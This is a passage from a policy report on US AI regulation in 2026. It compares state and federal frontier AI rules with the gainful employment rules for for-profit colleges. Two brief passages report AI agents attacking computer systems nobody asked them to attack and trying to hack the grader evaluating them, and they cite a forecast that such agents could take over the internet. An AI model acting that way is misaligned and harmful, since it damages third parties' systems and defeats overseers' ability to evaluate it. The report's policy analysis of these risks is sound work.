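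On September 4 the judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

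These rulings show that Trump's order has not stopped a state law on its own, but they don't settle whether states may regulate AI. The administration's lawsuit helped stop only one law, Colorado's, which the state's governor already wanted to replace.

### Why the administration became more cautious

While the Justice Department was challenging state laws, the White House grew more worried about the models themselves. One worry was that someone could use a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break into hospitals, banks or government systems.

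Anthropic and the administration first tried to limit who could use Mythos. But Klare writes that experts quickly realized other companies, including some in China, had similar models or soon would. Restricting one model would then achieve little, and the better defense was to find and fix the flaws before attackers used them.

Klare's other reason was that models had got around their developers' restrictions. An advocate for AI safeguards also told The New York Times in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". The evidence about hacking probably mattered more, because the order that followed deals almost entirely with cybersecurity.

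The administration was also angry with Anthropic. In February 2026 the company had insisted that the Defense Department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to court.

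### The June order and memorandum

On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models after tech leaders had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he was concerned the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a milder version in private on June 2. It gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, while the original would have given it 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

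Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works as follows:

1. The government develops classified tests of how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
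4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. These would include companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can fix their systems early.

The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

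Every step is voluntary for developers, and Trump's order bars its use to create a licensing system. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. It reflects a change in the government's attitude but leaves developers' legal duties unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to voluntary testing in 2024, and Biden's reporting duty had been compulsory.

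Testing what a model can do is probably a better way to identify dangerous models than Biden's threshold, which was based on the computing power used to train them. But because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to tell if a later administration raises the tests' threshold so high that no model qualifies.

On June 6 Trump signed a memorandum on the government's use of AI for national security. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test it rigorously. It banned the use of advanced AI for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic had asked for a broader ban, since this one still allows surveillance that is authorized and lawful. The memorandum also let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare reads this provision as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

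### The task force and the chip rule

Trump's public statements remained inconsistent. On September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Like the June review, the task force exists at the president's discretion, so he or a successor can disband it.

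The chip rule of November 19, 2026, is binding. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, without having to import them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a license if they are for a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the wait between its major models to roughly double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

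Eighteen months after dropping Biden's chip rule, the administration had written its own, narrower licensing rule aimed at China. Like Biden's, it is an interim final rule, so a later administration could remove it as quickly as this one issued it.

### The state laws on frontier developers

The chip rule restricts who can use American hardware. The main duties on how American companies build and release their models come from California, New York and Illinois.

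California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

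New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also covers frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and they must publish safety frameworks too, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state laws. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, named the act as a target in a letter because it could make New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported.

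Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time as New York's law. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. A published framework is a company's own account of what it does, so without an audit, a state may learn that a company ignored its framework only after something has gone wrong.

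| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's June 2026 order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order | Executive order | State statute |
| Which models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What developers do | Report training plans and test results to the government | Give the government early access | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
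| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force | In force |

These laws are fairly mild, partly because governors rejected stricter versions. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators accepted a version closer to California's.

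Colorado weakened its law after passing it, while California and New York made most of their compromises before theirs took effect. The California and New York laws also regulate far fewer organizations. Colorado's first law would have applied to employers, hospitals, lenders and schools throughout the state, and many of them lobbied against it. SB 53 applies to a handful of very rich companies, most of which already published safety frameworks. These differences give the frontier laws a better chance of lasting, although courts have not tested them and two of the three have not taken effect.

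### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). Five days after the vote, CBS News estimated that they would hold at least 54 Senate seats and around 256 House seats in January, with some races still undecided (*2026 midterm election live updates*, 2026).

The result lets Democrats block a federal ban on state AI laws, though the Republican-controlled Senate had already rejected one almost unanimously. They still cannot pass AI laws alone. They lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump has promised to veto their agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. Trump can therefore keep,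 change or revoke his AI orders until January 2029.

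## Where the comparison between colleges and AI companies holds and where it fails

New presidents undid both the 2014 gainful employment rule and most of the federal AI rules of 2023 and 2024, but the industries those rules covered are very different. The thousands of for-profit colleges depend on federal aid and change their programs slowly, while the handful of frontier developers earn their own money and change their models every few months. The hospitals, lenders and employers that use AI have more in common with colleges than the developers do.

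### What the government can withhold

The Education Department penalizes a career program by refusing to pay for it, and it doesn't have to prove in court that the college broke a law. Few for-profit colleges could ignore the threat of losing that money.

Frontier developers get their money from customers and investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit two quarters in a row. The government also buys AI and can put conditions in its contracts, but this gives it much less power than it has over for-profit colleges. Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms in February 2026 and was designated a "supply chain risk" as a result. Seven months later, Karpf thought the company was winning the AI race, whereas a for-profit college that lost its federal money would probably have closed.

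A rule for developers therefore needs some other legal basis. Biden used the Defense Production Act, and the Trump administration has used export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and calls this a de facto licensing system. Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

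Officials had stretched an old power to cover a new problem, as the Education Department did with the words "gainful employment". But colleges got far more protection, because a program lost aid only after repeated failures and its college could appeal. Bullock writes that Anthropic got no due process and that the government seemed caught by surprise. He considers the legal basis questionable whether or not the decision was wise.

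Colleges can also avoid conditions on federal money by giving up the money. A beauty school that dislikes the 2026 earnings test can stop offering federal loans, and many in Texas already operate without them. An AI developer can't avoid the duties in California's SB 53 so easily, because they don't depend on funding. That makes direct duties stronger, but it also gives companies more ways to challenge them. The colleges' lawsuits were mostly about what Congress meant by "gainful employment", while xAI argues that state AI laws violate the First Amendment. If the courts agree with xAI, legislators won't be able to fix the problem with clearer wording.

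### Thousands of programs, a handful of developers

The Education Department could score thousands of career programs in 2017 because each had at least 30 graduates whose debts and earnings it could average. Nobody can score frontier developers that way because the harms that worry regulators most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are too rare to average.

With so few companies, officials or outside experts can examine each one closely instead, whereas the Education Department could never have put a team in every college. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of independent evaluators the same access as its employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic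 and OpenAI have committed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The small number of AI companies also creates a problem. A rule for five companies is almost a decision about each of them, so a government can use it to reward friends and punish critics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave him reason to worry about this.

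Outside inspectors may also depend on the companies they inspect. Under Illinois's new law, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete over who causes their customers the least trouble. The audits don't start until 2028, so this is still a prediction. But accreditors also rely on fees from the colleges they approve, and one accreditor, ACICS, approved campuses of Corinthian and ITT.

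### An industry that disagrees with itself

For-profit colleges mostly wanted the same thing from Washington, which made campaigns like the one of 2010–11 easier to run. AI companies do not.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. The first 1,134 signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

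Company heads followed on September 12, when Amodei published his call for a slower pace. The four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI also said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

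Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that AI needs an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that people won't use AI agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have a strong reason to make their models behave. He also said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said developers should stop to fix an unsafe product but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Both statements are in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

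Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that customers notice. Someone whose agent deletes their files will probably switch to another. The argument doesn't work when a model helps a user break into a hospital's computers, because the user got what they wanted. Even dissatisfied customers can be slow to react. For-profit colleges also needed to attract students, but many students discovered the problem only after they had borrowed and left.

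Karpf has a different objection, that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the company in the lead. A slowdown could protect Anthropic from its rivals. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to them first. That doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it suggests that Karpf's objection is a reason for the government to set the pace, rather than a reason to have no rules.

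Endorsing a slower pace is also easier than accepting a law. Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal five months after his company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI law. Bullock calls the safety framework xAI published under SB 53 bare-bones, although the company technically complied. OpenAI said it would keep supporting state safety laws, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to a political network that wants a single national standard to override them.

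### Political money on both sides

That network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its other main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

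AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is about five times what for-profit colleges reportedly spent on lobbyists and strategists in 2010–11, but much of the AI money went to opposing sides.

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore did not get a clear opponent of regulation.

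The networks did not divide neatly by party either. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent. For-profit colleges had also hired well-connected Democrats, but by 2017 the fight over their rules had split fairly predictably by party.

By late October, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Sledge attributes this to the public having turned against the industry. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

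Voters who oppose data centers could become the organized supporters that the college rules lacked. People near a planned data center know who their neighbors are, while students cheated by the same college rarely met. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. But someone who votes against a data center may not care whether the government tests AI models. Amodei thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic worries.

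The split in the industry should make a rule for frontier developers somewhat harder to repeal than the 2014 rule was. DeVos repealed a rule that the main trade group opposed, while a president who repealed a testing law might have to overrule some of the companies it covered. Those companies could stop supporting the law, though, if the tests became expensive or their position in the race changed.

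### Competition with China

Officials writing AI rules usually have to consider whether a strict rule would help China, a concern that didn't arise with rules for beauty schools. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his order on frontier models because he worried that it could weaken America's lead.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore opposes a pause and wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States pursues safety talks with China. Huang has been on the other side of this dispute all year, according to the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

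Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop. But he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He asks how big a lead would have to be and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make its factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

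Politicians can cite China as a reason to oppose a rule without answering these questions. Fear of China also protects some rules. The Trump administration dropped Biden's chip rule in 2025 but wrote its own eighteen months later because it still wanted to keep advanced computing power from Chinese companies. It did not bring back Biden's requirement that American developers file reports.

A government can also act quickly when national security is a concern. The Commerce Department issued both chip rules before considering public comments, which the Education Department normally can't do.

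### Why deployers are more like colleges

Like for-profit colleges, the hospitals, lenders and employers that use AI number in the many thousands, and some depend on federal money. Most hospitals take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and must meet federal conditions to do so. Officials could add a condition about AI tools, much as the Education Department set conditions for Title IV. Banks rely on federal deposit insurance and already have federal examiners. Most other employers have no such tie to the government.

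Deployers also make enough decisions for officials to measure the results. An employer that screens thousands of applicants has a rejection rate for each racial group, and a lender has a denial rate for each. Like the debt-to-earnings rate, these rates measure what happens to people, so officials can use them without understanding how the software works. But a gap between groups may come from who applied, just as a college's debt-to-earnings rate partly reflects who enrolled.

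The politics are similar too. People harmed by a tool usually don't know each other, and many never learn that software was involved, while the deployers are already organized. In the last quarter of 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce spent $17.96 million on lobbying, the National Association of Realtors $15.85 million and the American Hospital Association $6.57 million, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*. These totals cover every issue the groups lobbied on, so they don't show how much went to AI. Colorado is better evidence, because its first AI law would have covered many kinds of deployers and the state weakened it before it took effect.

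| | For-profit colleges | Deployers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands | Many thousands | A handful |
| Federal money | Most of their income | Important to hospitals, minor for most employers | Some contracts |
| What officials can measure | Graduates' debt and earnings | Rejections, denials, patients' health | How models perform in tests |
| Position on new rules | Mostly opposed | Often opposed to broad duties | Divided |
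| Pace of change | Slow | Fairly slow | Very fast |

The comparison between colleges and organizations that use AI has limits. Training is a for-profit college's whole business, but a hospital uses AI to support other work and can drop a tool that causes trouble. A college also knows what it teaches, while a lender that buys a scoring model may not know how the model works, so a rule that covered only the lender would miss faults that only the developer could find.

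Amodei would be strict with AI developers and more relaxed about fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he worries more that regulators will slow down good treatments than that they will miss dangerous ones. He also runs a company that sells AI, so lighter rules for its customers would benefit him. His argument is reasonable for drugs, which already go through heavy regulatory testing, but much weaker for hiring software, which federal law doesn't require anyone to test before use.

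### Eight years to the first scores

The Education Department announced its first gainful employment project in May 2009 and published its first official scores in January 2017. If work on an AI rule had started in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and taken as long, the first results would come in July 2030.

AI developers have made great progress in much shorter periods. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. Anthropic reported in October that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

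| Length of time | Education Department | AI |
|---|---|---|
| About half a year | The least time it needs to write a student aid rule (149 days) | Claude's share of leading Anthropic's research and development rises from under 1% to 26% |
| Four years | From publishing the 2011 tests to putting their replacement into effect | Models go from struggling with a line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies |
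| Seven years and eight months | From announcing the first rule to publishing the first scores | From GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, to Claude writing over 90% of Anthropic's code |

The first row makes the Department look faster than it was, because its 149 days don't include the wait for the master calendar. The other rows may make it look slower than it was, because the eight years included a defeat in court. A clear statute can save a lot of time. After Congress passed the 2025 budget law, the Department finished a new rule within a year. But no program can lose its loans under that rule until the 2028–29 award year, three years after the law passed. Congress is even slower on AI. By Legis1's count, it had introduced 145 AI bills and passed one.

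The college rules are also slow because graduates need time to earn money. The January 2017 scores mostly described people who had graduated four and a half to six and a half years earlier. The later rules use earnings from three or four years after graduation. Under the 2026 rule, a program that got worse in 2027 would first get bad earnings results in about 2031, and it would lose its loans only after a second failure.

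This delay is tolerable because a medical assistant program doesn't change much in four years, so its old graduates are a reasonable guide to its new ones. A four-year-old AI model is a poor guide to a new one, but officials can test the new model for hacking ability before its release. AI rules would therefore suffer less than the college rules from slow data like the Department's, but more from slow procedures.

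The speed of AI development can also make its effects on the public seem faster than they are. Amodei said in September that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value. Hospitals and employers adopt new tools much more slowly than developers build them, so regulators have more time to make rules for them than for developers.

### A lasting rule can be an outdated one

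The Department could have kept the formula in the college rules for decades because its limits were ratios or comparisons. A program whose graduates spend 8% of their earnings on loan payments is about as affordable in 2026 as it was in 2014. The poverty line is updated every year, and the earnings test uses current pay for people with only a high school diploma.

The computing threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53 is fixed at 10²⁶ operations used in training, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, one eighth of the threshold. A company could then train a model as capable as those the threshold once covered without reporting anything.

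The threshold can also become outdated as developers use more computing. If the biggest developers quadrupled the computing they use every year, their largest models would use 64 times as much after three years, and many models far behind the frontier would have crossed the threshold. It will cover too many models if lawmakers wanted to cover only the few leading companies, but it will miss more and more models if they were worried about a certain level of danger. It also doesn't account for improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer on a problem.

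There is still a good case for thresholds, because before training starts a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, but officials have no model to test. Amodei proposes using a computing threshold only to decide which models must be tested, with the results determining whether the government may block them. A threshold set too low leads to some unnecessary testing, while one set too high lets dangerous models go untested.

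Lawmakers could let an agency update the threshold, as Biden's order let the Commerce Department write its own definition. But officials with that power could usually raise the threshold as well as lower it. Education secretaries could likewise tighten or loosen their rules because "gainful employment" was undefined. A detailed AI statute would be harder for a new president to weaken but would become outdated sooner.

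Broad wording helps when the duty doesn't depend on the technology, as with the duty lenders have had since the 1970s to explain a denial of credit. Broad wording suits deployers of AI better than developers, since a denied loan means the same thing whatever software produced it. An equally simple duty is harder to write for a developer whose next model may have abilities nobody has seen before.

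Amodei made a similar argument to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have required pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead and now wants compulsory testing. This account is partly right, though convenient for Anthropic, which would have had to obey the stricter rules. Biden's threshold was not based on the hacking skills that later worried the White House. But his order also required developers to share safety test results, which might have given officials earlier warning.

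### When delay does permanent harm

Delaying a college rule by a year causes roughly a year's worth of harm. The teachers' unions cited estimates that the 2019 repeal would cost taxpayers about $530 million a year. The government can repair some of the harm afterward by canceling loans, as it agreed to do for $6 billion of them in 2022, but it can't give students back the years they spent or the college places they never took up.

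Some of the harm from AI might be impossible to repair. For example, a developer can't recall the copies of a model's weights after publishing them, and a government can't undo an epidemic. In the summer of 2026, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers that would be hard to remove.

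Amodei's forecast may be wrong about the timing or the scale, but the possible loss is large enough that waiting for better evidence is riskier with AI than it was with colleges. The Education Department could study bad programs for years while the harm from waiting grew steadily.

Slowing AI down can cause permanent harm as well. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slower pace could delay other cures. Amodei still thinks an extra year or two before models reach dangerous levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to study how their models go wrong. He considered a pause pointless in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the models available then. If he is right, a rule that slows development would help only if it took effect after models became capable enough to study for this purpose and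 before they became dangerous.

Irreversible harm is therefore a strong argument for being ready to act, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would work. Biden's reporting duty would have required companies to tell officials about their safety tests, but it wouldn't have stopped any agents. The September incident reports and evaluator plans address the problem more directly, though developers have mostly accepted them voluntarily.

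### What carries over anyway

An AI regulator would depend on someone else's data, as the Education Department did. The 2014 rule stopped working when the Social Security Administration stopped sending earnings figures. AI companies hold most of the data a regulator would need, such as how much computing they used and what their models did in tests. A developer that voluntarily lets evaluators work in its offices can withdraw that access, so a legal right of access matters as much as the test.

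AI data can also mislead officials because the systems being tested may interfere with the test. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to hack their own grader, whereas graduates don't change their tax returns to improve a college's score. Colleges did improve their figures in other ways, such as postponing borrowers' payments so that fewer counted as in default. Testing AI quickly and often would help, but officials would need to keep changing the tests.

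Slow procedure also affects rules for both colleges and AI companies. It makes formal repeal harder, but it also tempts officials to stop applying a rule without repealing it, as they did with the 2014 rule and Biden's chip rule. Some AI agencies can avoid the slowest steps by issuing interim rules or using export controls. That helps in an emergency, but it gives companies less chance to object and lets the next administration change course with as little warning.

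A rule that targets part of an industry invites complaints about fairness, as when DeVos objected that the 2014 rule singled out for-profit colleges. California's heaviest duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a startup with rich investors and few customers could train an equally dangerous model and face much lighter duties.

Revenue is a sensible measure for now, because the companies with the most capable models are mostly very rich. It will become less useful if training gets cheaper. Legislators could extend the duties to smaller developers or to the businesses that use their models, but each extension would create new opponents. When Congress extended the earnings test to public and nonprofit colleges, it addressed DeVos's complaint but gave those colleges' drama and teaching programs a reason to oppose the test.

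## How the AI bills of 2026 would stand up to a change of government

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier developers. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would put the main duties in statute, which a new president can't repeal alone. But a president who disliked the law could still stop much of it from working, because its strictest part depends on officials the administration appoints.

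### The proposals and where they stand

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's heaviest duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish safety frameworks and have licensed auditors check them every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that most of the duties closely followed the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

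In July the two sponsors turned the parts about frontier developers into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House received it on July 23 and sent it to two committees. As of September, the bill tracker LegiScan listed no further action (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the two-year Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

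A separate bill by Obernolte would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, into law. A House committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it became law, a later president could not close the center by order. But under the Great American AI Act draft, the commerce secretary would choose the center's director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, so a new administration could still change the center's priorities.

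Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to go further. In June 2026 he argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as airplanes must at the Federal Aviation Administration. His November outline, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The outline is only advice to legislators.

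The college rules failed in specific ways, and each failure suggests a question to ask about a new law.

| | 2014 gainful employment rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the duties? | In a regulation | In the statute, with details left to the Commerce Department | In the statute, but outside assessments wait for Commerce |
| Who supplies the data? | Social Security | Developers and their auditors | Developers and their auditors |
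| Who has the heaviest duties? | Career programs | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Can officials update the thresholds? | Yes, by a new rulemaking | They recommend changes every year from 2028 | They can raise them but not lower them |
| Who can enforce it? | Only the Education Department | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general, with limits |
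| What happens to state law? | Nothing | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | No end date, but fewer subjects |

### Duties that wait for an official

The FRONTIER Act has three levels of duties, and each level adds to the one before:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
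- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year it must hire an independent auditor to check that it did.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a verifier licensed by Commerce. The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the yearly audit does not.

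The frameworks and yearly audits become compulsory a year after the law passes, whatever Commerce does. Very large developers, however, do not have to use a licensed verifier until a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. Commerce must write the licensing rules within 180 days but has no deadline for granting a license, and if it never grants one, this requirement never takes effect.

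The sponsors wrote it this way because the June draft made developers hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law passing, which would have been impossible if Commerce had not licensed any. But the new wording lets officials cancel the strictest part of the law by doing nothing. Congress could instead set a date after which developers may hire any qualified auditor if no licensed one exists.

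Deadlines for agencies don't solve the problem either. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI governance centered on North Carolina, cites an earlier review of 45 federal AI requirements. The reviewers could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of them from public records. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee that an agency will act.

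Bullock also found that the June draft might not require a developer to fix the problems its auditor identified. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about a verifier's findings, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. But whether the developer must act on the findings would depend mainly on regulations that Commerce would write and a later administration could rewrite.

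### Data that a successor can't easily cut off

The FRONTIER Act protects access to data better than the 2014 rule did. Developers publish their frameworks, model reports and redacted audits on their own websites, so no official can cut off the information by letting an agreement expire, as happened with the earnings figures. Auditors and verifiers also have a legal right to see unredacted records and talk to staff.

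State attorneys general get only the redacted versions. They can complain that a company has blacked out too much, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, decides whether it has. If any verifiers exist, they can refer violations directly to the states.

Employees could fill some of this gap, since they know what a company is doing even when the government doesn't ask. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can confidentially report safety incidents. But the bill does not protect employees from being fired for reporting, and the reports go to the Commerce Department.

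### Thresholds that only go up

Every two years Commerce must review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. It can raise them by regulation but cannot lower them.

Raising the thresholds makes sense if computing gets cheaper and the law starts to cover companies that pose little danger. But more efficient training could also let a dangerous model fall below 10²⁶ operations, and officials would need a new law to cover it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure companies that the rules would not spread to them without a vote in Congress. However, one administration can raise the thresholds and the next may be unable to lower them again.

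Coverage is also narrower than in the draft. The heaviest duties now apply only to companies with both large revenue and large spending, so a startup that spent $20 billion of investors' money but had only $3 billion in revenue over three years would not need a licensed verifier. It would still need a framework and a yearly audit. That is an improvement on California's law, where the heaviest duties depend on revenue alone.

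The bill does not cover deployers. States could still regulate how employers, hospitals and lenders use AI, as long as they imposed no duties on how developers train, test or release models.

### Enforcement by the states

Only the Education Department could enforce the gainful employment rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. When states sued over the delays to the 2014 rule, they failed in 2020 to prove that the delays had injured them. They would not have to prove that kind of injury under the FRONTIER Act, because Congress would have authorized the suits and the defendant would be the developer.

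This is probably the bill's best protection against a hostile administration, but two provisions weaken it. States opt in "pursuant to" Commerce regulations, and Commerce may write those regulations but doesn't have to. If it never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had properly opted in.

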